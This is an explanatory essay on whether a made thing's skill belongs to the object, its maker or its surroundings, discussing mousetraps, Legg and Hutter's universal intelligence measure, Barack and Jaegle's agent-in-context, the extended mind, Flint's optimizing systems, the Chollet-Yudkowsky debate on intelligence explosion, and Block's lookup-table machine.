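# Where intelligence lies: in the object, its creator or its surroundings

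## The question and the ideas it needs

Many made things do a task well without anything that resembles thought. It is then unclear whether the skill belongs to the object, to whoever or whatever made it, or to the surroundings in which it works. Philosophers, anthropologists and AI researchers answer this question differently, partly because they use the word "intelligence" for different things.

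A mousetrap is about the simplest case. Someone fixes a spring, a bar and a trigger plate to a board, puts the trap by the kitchen wall and goes to bed. While the maker sleeps, a mouse steps on the plate and the bar comes down. What was good at catching the mouse?

### Three candidate answers

One answer is the trap, which caught the animal and would have done so even if its maker had died overnight. *Vogel's Net*, an essay by the anthropologist Alfred Gell (1996) on whether animal traps could count as art, gives this answer some support. Gell describes an African arrow trap as a kind of robot that stands in for the hunter: a cord senses the animal's touch, the trigger works as a switch, and a bent bow holds the energy. He writes that once the trap exists, the hunter's skill and knowledge are "truly located in the trap". Someone who knew nothing about the animal could work out some of its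 habits from the trap's shape.

Another answer is the trap together with its maker. Gell supports this too, in the same passage. He says the trap is not really clever or deceitful, because the hunter knows how the animal will respond and turns that against it. This is compatible with his other remark, since one is about where the knowledge came from and the other is about where it is now. The question "whose skill was it?" can mean either.

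The remaining candidate is the trap in a house where mice run along the walls. According to the US National Park Service's *Proper Use and Placement of Snap Traps*, rodents avoid open spaces and prefer to crawl along walls, so the trigger should face the wall, and a trap in the right place needs no bait. UC IPM's *House Mouse*, a pest-control guide from the University of California, likewise recommends setting traps along walls, in dark corners and where there are droppings. A trap moved to the middle of the floor is still the same object by the same maker, but it is less likely to catch a mouse.

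Gell retells a clearer example that a Fang epic singer in West Africa told the anthropologist Boyer. A snare with a running knot fails on chimpanzees because a chimpanzee that feels a snag stops to think instead of bolting. Pygmy hunters therefore use a thin thread that catches the animal's arm. The chimpanzee pulls on it gently to see what will happen, and a poisoned arrow drops. An antelope would have run away. This is a storyteller's account, not a trapping record, but it illustrates that each device works only because of what a particular animal tends to do.

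We don't have to choose among the object, its creator and its surroundings. The essay *The ground of optimization* does not separate an optimizer from what it optimizes. It defines an optimizing system as a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target states, from a broad range of starting points and despite disturbances. A house with one mousetrap hardly qualifies, since the trap stays shut once it has gone off. If the system also includes the trap's maker, who empties and resets it every morning, the house does tend back towards having no mice.

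In AI safety, what people test, restrict or trust depends on the answer. If a dangerous capability lies in a model alone, evaluators can test only the model. If it lies in the model together with its tools and users, testing the model by itself can miss the capability, and taking away a tool might remove it.

### Capability, intelligence, goal-directedness, agency

The artifact is the made thing whose capability is in question, such as a trap, a program or a trained model. The creation process is whatever shaped the artifact to its task, such as a designer, a training run or natural selection. The system boundary determines which parts count as the thing being judged, and it is in a different place under each candidate answer.

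Capability is how reliably something brings about a given result under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a trap's chance of catching any mouse tonight in this kitchen is probably much lower than its chance of holding a mouse that has stepped on the plate. Capability also concerns what would happen under those conditions, so a trap in a drawer still has it. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, make this point with the idea of a disposition. A fragile glass is one that would break if somebody dropped it, even if nobody ever does. They also distinguish having very little capability from having none. A rock has no potential for tennis at all, so it does not count as a very bad tennis player.

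Intelligence, as most AI researchers use the word, is wider. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, drew on definitions by psychologists and other experts and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *The Start Button Problem* (2025) still lists this among the main definitions of general machine intelligence. A mousetrap has capability and next to no intelligence in this sense, since it does one thing. Its maker has plenty of intelligence and, without a trap, little capability at catching mice. (Barack and Jaegle define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, which is closer to capability as defined above. Some of their quarrel with the rest of the field is over the word.)

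Something is goal-directed if it acts as it does because of where the action leads, so that it would act differently if the action led elsewhere. Suppose the trap's closing bar now also opens a cage and lets ten more mice into the kitchen. The trap still snaps, but a maker who knew about the cage would leave it unset. So the maker is goal-directed and the trap is not, even though "for catching mice" is a fair description of the trap. Conversely, a person chasing a mouse around the kitchen with a broom is goal-directed but usually fails to catch it. A thermostat is harder to classify because it responds to a temperature that it has itself changed.

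Of the four ideas, agency has the least settled definition. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds that the leading definitions it compares all include goal-directed behaviour but differ on what the goals are. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adds that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans, and repeats an older complaint that the definitions use undefined words such as "action" and "goal".

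*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the most useful account of agency for this report. It bases agency on three properties that come in degrees: goal-directedness, intelligence, and affordances, which are ways of acting on the world. A mousetrap has an affordance, a spring strong enough to kill, but almost no intelligence or goal-directedness. The paper's own example of something that lacks goal-directedness is a language model that has only learned the distribution of human text, though further training typically gives it goals. Safety proposals can reduce any of the three properties, and the paper focuses on limiting affordances and eliminating goal-directedness.

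*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), however, argues that we can't say whether a system is an agent without prior commitments, including a choice of where the system ends and its environment begins. The trap alone is not an agent, but the trap together with a maker who baits, moves and resets it is one by any of the definitions above, even though the trap itself is unchanged. The paper also calls the choice of boundary arbitrary. This is harder to accept, because someone who wants to know whether the trap will go off while the maker is away has a good reason to leave the maker out.

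### Policies, and what lies behind them

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every input or history of inputs. The mousetrap's policy is to hold the bar until something presses the plate hard enough, then release it.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the idea with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins are tossed. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to always guess one, which wins half the rounds. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, one head comes up in only 18% of rounds and two heads in 81%. A policy that keeps count of the results and switches its guess will soon do far better than always guessing one. A learner also has a policy, because what it has seen so far is part of its input.

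We can judge an artifact by its behaviour, which means looking only at its policy, or by its inner structure, which means asking how it arrives at the action. If a person hid inside a second mousetrap, watched the plate and dropped the bar by hand whenever something pressed it, the two traps would look alike from outside. But unlike the first trap, which contains a bent wire, the second would contain a purpose and a good deal of knowledge about mice.

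There are decent arguments for considering only behaviour. Barack and Jaegle point out that people's brains differ, sometimes dramatically, without the people differing in intelligence. If intelligence were a particular mechanism, every difference in the brain's wiring would make a different intelligence. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) gives a more practical reason. It is uncertain how anyone could establish whether an AI system has mental states, so the paper describes systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals.

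*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this is circular. If observers infer agency from outward behaviour alone, behaviour becomes the criterion for agency, and they will label a mimic an agent too. People may then assign moral responsibility or moral standing to systems that warrant neither.

Part of this dispute goes away once one distinguishes a policy, which covers every possible input, from the few responses that anyone has tested. The person in the box would probably hold the bar back if a child's finger touched the plate. If so, the two traps had different policies all along, but no one had tried an input on which they differed. Looking inside is one way to guess at behaviour on untested inputs, so it is useful even to someone who cares only about behaviour. The dispute remains in the rarer case of two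 artifacts that would respond identically to every input and still differ inside.

### The standard view as a formula

Barack and Jaegle, who oppose it, describe the standard analysis in AI and psychology as resting on three assumptions: intelligence is a property of individual agents, it is general, and a single scale can rank everything that has it. Legg and Hutter's measure is a very exact statement of that view. In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent sends back an action. The agent's score is

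Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent, which for the purposes of the formula is just its policy: a function from the history so far to the next action, or to probabilities over actions.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
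- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, averaged over chance. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed idealized computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string generally has no short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most. Legg and Hutter take this from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.
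- Σ (sigma) is the instruction to add everything up, and Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights strongly favor simple environments, as some invented figures show. An environment with a complexity of 5 bits has a weight of 1/32, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An artifact that earns the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about one millionth across the two. An artifact that earns half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 1/64, roughly sixteen thousand times as much. This is why Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played superb chess, scores very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions.

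The averaging also limits the effect of luck, because one lucky result in one odd environment adds almost nothing to a sum over all environments. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty banknotes and hands one over each time the player says "yes", but will shoot the player for saying "yes" in the thirteenth round. A dim player who has missed the pattern may say "no" then and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard "yes" as the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

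Two artifacts with the same policy earn the same expected reward in every environment, so they get the same score. The formula has no term for the creation process, so it makes no difference if a designer spent ten years on one artifact and the other came about by accident. The formula also has no term for inner structure, so one artifact may work out its answers while the other reads them from a gigantic lookup table. Legg and Hutter accept this openly, because what matters to them is how well a thing works.

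The environment drops out less obviously. Each V(π, μ) depends on both the policy and the environment, just as a catch depends on both the trap and the kitchen. But the measure sums over all environments, using the same weights for every agent, so the total varies only with the policy and can be treated as a property of the agent. Because it combines all environments, the total is a poor guide to how an artifact will do in any one of them. The goal is also outside the agent, since the environment supplies the reward. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system, but they fold it into the environment for convenience.

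The measure also has technical limits. No program can compute K in general, so the formula works as a definition but not as a practical test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The choice of reference machine can also change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter expected this effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine is simple. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice "highly nontrivial", so the ranking may depend partly on a convention unrelated to the agents.

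The formula also needs a policy to work on, so someone must already have drawn the system boundary. The trap alone has a policy of releasing when pressed. The trap plus a maker who moves it along the wall after every empty night has a different policy, which depends on history and can exploit patterns that the trap alone cannot. The two systems can get different scores, and both scores would be correct.

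## What the environment contributes

Barack and Jaegle hold that each task has a right place for the boundary around what is being judged, though sometimes a blurry one, and that it lies outside the agent. In the standard view, someone has to choose whether to judge the trap alone or the trap with its maker, and either choice is acceptable. By "agent" Barack and Jaegle mean only a policy and the machinery that carries it out. They attribute intelligence to an agent-in-context, which is the agent together with the parts of its surroundings that the task depends on. They intend this as a claim about the world, not about how people use the word "intelligent" or how to test for intelligence.

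### Dispositions and their parts

They start their argument by defining intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, and this disposition comes in degrees. Someone who makes barely edible pancakes still has some disposition to make pancakes, and a better cook has more of it.

It is harder to say which object has a given disposition. When a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket are joined in a circuit, a bulb screwed into the socket lights. The battery alone produces current but has no path for it, the wire alone has no current to conduct, and the socket alone can only pass on current it receives. Barack and Jaegle consider each part and each pair of parts, and none of them can light a bulb. The disposition to light a bulb therefore belongs to the three parts together, although each part contributes a disposition of its own.

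Which parts count is less obvious with a person in a city, so Barack and Jaegle propose a test. It relies on a device from the philosopher C. B. Martin called the electrofink, or "fink", which makes a live wire go dead whenever a battery touches it. The wire is disposed to conduct electricity but never does. Martin concluded that having a disposition can't simply mean that a certain response would follow a certain stimulus. Barack and Jaegle reply that the wire as it actually is would still conduct electricity, because a fink is always something extra.

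An autofink would be a system that is its own fink, meaning that it has a disposition but some part of it always stops the disposition from showing. Barack and Jaegle argue that no such thing can exist. If a system is disposed to light bulbs, then screwing in a bulb would produce light, but if one of the system's own parts would prevent this, it would not. Both can't be true, so whenever something looks like an autofink, either the disposition isn't there or it belongs to some other system. The battery alone looks like an autofink if it is credited with lighting bulbs, and the contradiction goes away once the system includes the wire and socket.

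### Three people finding their way

Barack and Jaegle then describe three people with Alzheimer's disease. Otto has to walk from his hotel to the Metropolitan Museum in Manhattan without any aids. He turns at random, backtracks, keeps clear of the traffic and the East River, and eventually gets there because the streets form a grid. Notto keeps a notebook of directions and gets there quickly. Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in the woods and wants to find his car, but he has nothing to steer by and can only wander.

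Otto and Wotto have the same equipment, so the difference between them lies in their surroundings. The grid helps by leaving fewer places to look. In a hypothetical example, a district has fifty street corners, with the museum at one of them, while the same area of thick wood has five thousand patches of ground, with the car visible from only one. The notebook contains an answer that someone worked out earlier, so Notto hardly needs to search.

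The same figures suggest that Wotto would also find his car eventually if he stayed inside the wood and had unlimited time and food. He and Otto differ in degree, and Barack and Jaegle acknowledge that they set the threshold so that Otto counts as navigating and Wotto doesn't.

From these cases they generalize that every agent alone is an autofink, since agents usually can't perform a task unless parts of their context are present. This seems to prove too much. A fragile glass won't break when dropped unless it lands on something hard, so by the same reasoning fragility would belong to the glass and the floor together. The battery, wire and socket can't light anything without a bulb, but Barack and Jaegle leave the bulb out of that system because they count screwing it in as the stimulus. They could treat Manhattan as a stimulus too, and at one point they do, when they say that Otto passes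 the test because he would navigate if placed in Manhattan. Later they write that Otto without Manhattan fails the test, although nothing about Otto has changed except that they no longer count Manhattan as a stimulus.

Missing surroundings also don't fit the definition of an autofink, which requires that something in the system itself blocks the disposition. Barack and Jaegle describe a person disposed to stay awake after a cup of coffee who won't in a room with too little oxygen. They don't conclude that the person lacked the disposition. By that standard, the woods are a fink for Wotto, who may still be disposed to find his way wherever there are streets.

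It remains true that skill transfers poorly between environments. Otto's chance of reaching a museum depends on the streets as well as on Otto, and his score in Manhattan doesn't predict how he will do in a forest. But we can express this by saying either that Otto-in-Manhattan can navigate or that Otto can navigate where there is a grid. Defining capability by stated conditions does the second. Barack and Jaegle come close to accepting that description. They allow that calling an agent intelligent can be shorthand for calling it intelligent in some context, and they write in a footnote that they would be content if people used "agent" for the whole agent-in-context.

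Another of their examples shows a drawback of the wide boundary. Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Mousterian period, has years of apprenticeship behind him. George, in the year 3000, pushes buttons that run a tool factory, and his output is far better than Fred's. But the factory keeps making parts, somewhat less efficiently, when George isn't paying attention. The two systems' scores don't show that Fred contributes most of the skill in his system and George very little in his.

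### The plant and its carbon dioxide

Barack and Jaegle raise an objection they call "profound". A plant is disposed to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do it, but the carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. Why, then, should the street grid be part of what is intelligent, rather than something outside Otto that he needs? Repeating the autofink test doesn't help, because if we keep adding things until the system works, we include everything the task requires, even the air Otto breathes.

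Under what Barack and Jaegle call the specificity condition, something in the surroundings belongs to the system only if the task requires it and it is not also present across other types of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis or do sums, so oxygen is not part of the system. The condition would also exclude Otto himself, since he is present at all his tasks. Barack and Jaegle exempt him by assumption, arguing that nobody can ask what belongs to an agent's context without first assuming an agent.

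Barack and Jaegle don't return to the plant, where the condition gives an awkward result. A plant uses carbon dioxide to make sugar and oxygen but not, at least in the short run, to turn towards a window. Carbon dioxide is therefore fairly specific to the task and ought to be part of the system after all. Conversely, if Notto also writes recipes and telephone numbers in his notebook, the condition excludes it from the system because it is present across several types of task, although he still finds the museum the same way. Treating all of these as one type of task, remembering things, would avoid this, but the result would then depend on how finely we sort tasks, and Barack and Jaegle say that how to tell tasks apart is an unresolved problem.

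They consider the autofink test necessary for identifying a system correctly. They claim only that the test and the specificity condition together handle a range of central cases, not that the two together are necessary or sufficient.

Another worry is that, if intelligence belongs to an agent-in-context, any change of context creates a new owner. Otto in the morning would then be a different system from Otto in the evening, and nobody could compare them. Barack and Jaegle answer with an analogy to fitting a line, y = mx + b, to data. The values of x and y differ from point to point, but the line is the same as long as the slope m and the intercept b stay fixed. Similarly, some features of a context can vary freely, while changing others makes a new system. Barack and Jaegle decline to say which features are which. This is a serious gap for anyone comparing, say, two AI models that run in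 different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and memory), because the comparison is fair only if the harnesses differ in features that can vary freely.

### The notebook as memory

The notebook comes from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which defended "active externalism", the view that the surroundings can play an active part in thinking. In their version, Otto is the one with the notebook. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she consulted her memory.

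This rests on the parity principle, which the philosopher Wheeler quotes in a later wording by Clark. According to the principle, a part of the world is part of the cognitive process while it works as a process that we would readily call cognitive if it went on inside a head.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because it does the job of memory. It is much less clear what mental process a street grid would replace, so Barack and Jaegle, who count the grid too, include more of the environment. But Clark and Chalmers make the stranger claim that the notebook partly constitutes Otto's beliefs, whereas Barack and Jaegle need only say that his success at finding the museum depends on it.

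The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that arguments of this kind confuse being coupled to a process with being part of it. In one of their examples, the metal strip in a thermostat expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, but the expansion happens in the strip, not in the room. Otto's thinking might likewise depend on the notebook at every step and still take place entirely in Otto. The plant objection is much the same point applied to dispositions.

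The charge is serious against the claim that Otto's mind extends into his notebook. It is less serious against a claim only about his success, because predicting whether Otto will turn up at the museum requires knowing about the notebook, whether or not it is part of his mind. But Barack and Jaegle move from "Otto's success depends on the grid" to "the grid is part of what is intelligent", and the specificity condition is too weak to support that step.

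Otto and his notebook contribute different things even if both are parts of one system. If someone changes the entry to 51st Street, Otto walks to the wrong place, sees no museum and may ask a passer-by. The notebook stays wrong until someone corrects it. If someone swaps the notebook for a good map, Otto gets there much as before. Otto supplies both the wish to reach the museum and the ability to recover from a mistake. A causal definition of agents can turn this asymmetry into a test.

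### Systems with no separate agent

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* reaches the system view without starting from an agent. Flint calls a process an optimizing system if it homes in on a few target states despite disturbances. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. At each step it calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from x. From x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses gradually rise to 1.41421. If someone changes the guess to 1.9 while the program is running, the slope becomes about 12.2, the next guess is about 1.888, and the guesses gradually fall back to 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

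Flint uses the term "basin of attraction" for the set of starting points that lead to the target, and he stresses that every basin has an edge. He also writes that the first guess can be any number, which isn't quite right. From −1 the program settles on minus the square root of two, and from 100 the guesses swing further and further from zero. Even here, success depends partly on where the process starts.

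The essay's example of a ball in a valley shows how to separate an agent's contribution from that of its surroundings. The ball rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, so the ball and valley by themselves form a weak optimizing system. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, it usually has nothing to do, and an observer who had only seen a clear slope might credit it with what gravity did. But if someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball stops there unless the robot lifts it over. The robot makes the system robust against barriers but also adds weaknesses, since one flipped bit in its memory could disable it or even reverse its goal.

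Flint uses "duality" for how far a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. When a robot moves a vase, the division is clear. A tree grows towards its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump, but no single part of it makes the rest grow. Natural selection may explain how such trees came to exist, but it doesn't drive this tree's growth. The DNA can't drive it alone either, because it depends on the machinery of the cell, and the cell depends on the water and energy that the whole tree collects.

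In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Daniel Filan proposed two awkward cases for any definition of this sort. One is a bottle cap, which keeps water inside a bottle, a tiny fraction of the places where the water could be. If optimization just meant bringing about an improbable arrangement, the cap would be an optimizer. The capped bottle doesn't qualify in Flint's framework, because the water starts inside and merely stays there, and a molecule that got out would have no tendency to return. *Defining optimization* also excludes the capped bottle, but notes that the case is troublesome because a very small change has drastically reduced what can happen next.

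The other case is a person's liver. Someone working to make money would stop if their liver failed, so one could ask whether the liver is optimizing for money. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that there is generally no answer to which part does the optimizing, just as there is no answer to whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

That avoids an absurd conclusion, but it stops before distinguishing the liver from the brain. If a banker received a monk's liver, she would presumably go on making money. A small change to her brain, however, might leave her pursuing something else with equal energy. Flint could have drawn this distinction using his own measure, retargetability, which is how easily a tiny change gives a system a new target while it remains an optimizing system. A reply to Filan's post draws a related distinction based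 on what each part can sense. The liver senses blood, which carries very little information about the banker's bank balance.

Flint's definition includes a ball in a valley and a growing tree, though neither has to think. It excludes a neural network that recognizes faces in a single pass. It also seems to exclude a program that finds a minimum with one line of algebra, because the program does not approach the answer gradually and so cannot be disturbed along the way. The definition is good for predicting where a whole system will end up, but less useful to someone who wants to take one part away and put it somewhere else.

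### Whether a better brain would be enough

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, used the role of surroundings to argue against the idea that an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems would design a better AI, which would design a still better one, until AIs far surpassed people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had coined the term "seed AI" for the first system in such a chain, answered the essay almost passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI.

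Chollet held that intelligence is "situational". He saw the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, other people and a culture. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He pointed to children who grew up in the wild and never acquired language, and to people of high potential 10,000 years ago, who had few challenges to use it on. He argued that most of our ability to solve problems, including the ability to design AI, is in our tools and our civilization, so improving only the brain would achieve about as much as speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory.

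He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. For example, three coin tosses can come out in eight ways. Of the two that begin with two heads, one ends in heads and the other in tails. If all eight are equally likely, no rule can predict the last toss better than a guess, and the same would be true after a thousand heads in a row.

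Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics but denies that it matters, because we don't live in a world where every sequence is equally likely. His example is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of heads after M heads and N tails at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so four heads and no tails give 5/6. A predictor that always predicts a 73% chance of heads is perfect for a coin with that bias but very inaccurate for one that lands heads 7% of the time. Laplace's rule gets close to the truth for either coin within a couple of hundred tosses. A person is more general still, and will notice a repeating heads-tails-tails pattern, while Laplace's rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads. Legg and Hutter's measure relies on a similar assumption when it gives simple environments more weight.

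This deals with the theorem, but Barack and Jaegle could still object that the world we live in is itself a context. They conclude that artificial general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible, and that any collection of tests, however broad, defines only the particular task of doing well on it. That is reasonable, but the conclusion rules out less than it seems to. A system that was better than the smartest human at everything people now do might fail to be general in their sense, and it would still do all those things. They answer that such a system could only arise in a changed context, in which humans would have new abilities too. That may be true, but it doesn't make the system any less capable.

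Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a wider split of this kind among researchers. Realists think of intelligence as one capacity that every system has more or less of, and pluralists think of it as many capacities, each tied to its setting. A desert ant, for example, finds its way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works very well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest. Oldenburg and colleagues warn, however, that if every creature that copes in its own niche is intelligent, the word stops distinguishing anything. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes a position between the two, rejecting a single scale from less to more intelligent but allowing that a system may have outstanding general intelligence and still fail at tasks that look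 obvious. Chollet is hard to place, because Oldenburg and colleagues list his 2019 test of abstract reasoning, ARC, among the realist projects, while Barack and Jaegle cite his paper of the same year in support of their doubts about generality.

Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and this didn't stop humans from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees. He thinks the children who grew up in the wild prove little. The brain's visual area also develops badly without light, but it doesn't follow that the skill of seeing is stored in the light. He adds that human Go players learn from a huge stock of past games and from living teachers, yet the program AlphaGo Zero overtook all of them after three days of playing against itself.

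The Go example is weaker than it looks, because the rules of Go fit inside a computer. AlphaGo Zero's entire environment ran there along with the player, as fast as the machine allowed, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. So it matters a good deal how much of its environment a system can run internally, and Yudkowsky's estimates allow for this. He guesses that processors a thousand times faster would speed up AI research at most fivefold, and that researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster might speed it up only fiftyfold, because they would still have to wait for experiments. Chollet expected better brains to make no qualitative difference to the pace.

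Chollet's and Yudkowsky's positions are both compatible with intelligence being situational. Even if success depends on both an agent and its surroundings, we still don't know how much improving only the agent would increase it. Chollet argues that the increase would be small, because science has advanced at a roughly constant rate for decades. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about the recent past, but he blames human bureaucracies and doesn't expect a single unified AI to have that problem.

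## What the creator contributes: lookup tables and other stored answers

A machine that follows stored instructions seems to be in the same position as Notto with his notebook. Since the first designs for computers, people have argued that any cleverness such a machine shows belongs to whoever supplied the instructions.

### Getting out what somebody put in

Ada Lovelace gave the best-known version of this claim in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing quotes her as writing that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to do. He replied that machines surprised him very often. He thought the claim wrongly assumed that someone who knows a fact also sees everything that follows from it.

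A few lines of code that try every possible divisor can find that 8,051 is 83 times 97. The programmer supplied a method and the user supplied a number, and neither had to know the answer. Burck (1964) rightly wrote in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and program, but that doesn't mean anyone already knew them. The theorems of geometry follow from a few axioms, yet people took centuries to find them.

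The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, attacked the claim because he thought it made people complacent. If a machine can produce only what people put into it, it seems to follow that people can always step in and change what it does. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but warned that they may not do so in time, just as a driver may react too late to stop a car from hitting a wall.

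Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, disagreed in the same journal four months later. In the shortened quotation in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and outputs only what has been put into it, apart from the occasional malfunction. He says that any intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. His view had not softened when he complained, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings.

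Samuel held this view even though he had written one of the first programs that learned to beat its author. He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn to play better draughts than its programmer in eight or ten hours of machine play. Wiener's figure was ten to twenty hours. Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete, partly redundant list of features that might matter. He didn't know how much weight each feature deserved, or whether it was good or bad to have.

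Wiener describes how game-playing programs of this kind learn. They score each possible move by a weighted sum of features, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and periodically reset the weights to those that best fit the wins in past games. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra piece counts for 4 points and an extra available move for 1. Being level on pieces with four extra moves then scores 4, and having an extra piece but three fewer moves scores 1, so the program chooses the first position. If the weight of a piece rises to 10 after a review of past games, the second position scores 7 and the program chooses that one instead. The programmer chose the two features and the rule for adjusting their weights, but the value of 10 came from the games.

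Samuel's denial is therefore right about some contributions and wrong about others. The learning method and the aim of winning at draughts came from him, and the program never acquired another aim. But he couldn't have written down the final weights, because he didn't know them, and he couldn't have chosen the program's moves, because it beat him. He could still say that his rules and the games together determined the weights, but in that sense his teachers and experience determined his skill as an engineer, and nobody would say that skill belonged to them.

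The program was not as strong as its reputation. In a celebrated game it beat Robert Nealey, a well-known player, with a move that a commentator called a masterstroke but *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes as a terrible blunder. Analysis by Chinook, a much stronger later program, found that Nealey missed a draw. But the program only had to play better than Samuel to show that a maker's skill doesn't limit the skill of what he makes.

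Wiener's argument supports the claim that control gets harder when a machine acts faster than anyone can work out what it is doing. It doesn't support his conclusion that programs like Samuel's escape the completely effective control of their makers, because Samuel could switch the machine off whenever he liked, even though he couldn't predict its moves.

Bruiger (2021) still defends Lovelace's claim in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, arguing that a tool shows only the derived intelligence of the agent who designs or uses it. He would credit an AI with intelligence of its own only if it were in effect an artificial organism, maintaining itself and acting for its own sake. This is a reasonable test of whose purposes a machine serves but a poor test of whose skill it has, because Samuel's program beat him even though it had no purposes of its own.

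### Block's machine

Samuel's program worked out its moves, but Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagines a machine that holds a sensible conversation without working anything out. He uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, not something that one person has more of than another.

Block argues against the idea that behaving intelligently is enough for being intelligent. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, say an hour, and tries to tell which is which. People and machines can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a large team of programmers who go through all of them and record every one in which the second speaker's remarks make sense. They might choose the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give.

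The machine then needs only a simple search. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types the fourth.

Block also describes a more compact version, a branching tree with one reply for each possible sequence of remarks by the judge. If the judge had only ten possible remarks at each turn and the conversation lasted five turns, the programmers would have to write 10 replies for the first turn, 100 for the second and so on up to 100,000 for the fifth, or 111,110 altogether.

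The machine would pass the test however clever the judge's questions were. Yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what happens inside the thing that produces it. The dispute about policies left this case open, in which two artifacts respond identically and differ only internally.

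Block does not extend this conclusion to every programmed machine. He argues that if people ever build a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence will be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it. With the recorded conversations, by contrast, somebody on the team thought of each joke, and a colleague could say "Jones thought of that pun". By this standard, Samuel's program played its own draughts, because no one had thought of its moves before it made them.

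The machine also differs from a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers only because a person at the other end hears the questions. Block's programmers never hear them. Their work ends before the conversation begins, so they could all be dead by then and the replies would be just as good. Block grants that the machine, unlike the radio, has the capacity to reply sensibly, and denies only that this capacity amounts to intelligence.

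Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man seems like a genius until someone finds out how he does it. But Block says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it instead of a team of clever people. It is unintelligent because it does almost no processing, not because its answers are second-hand.

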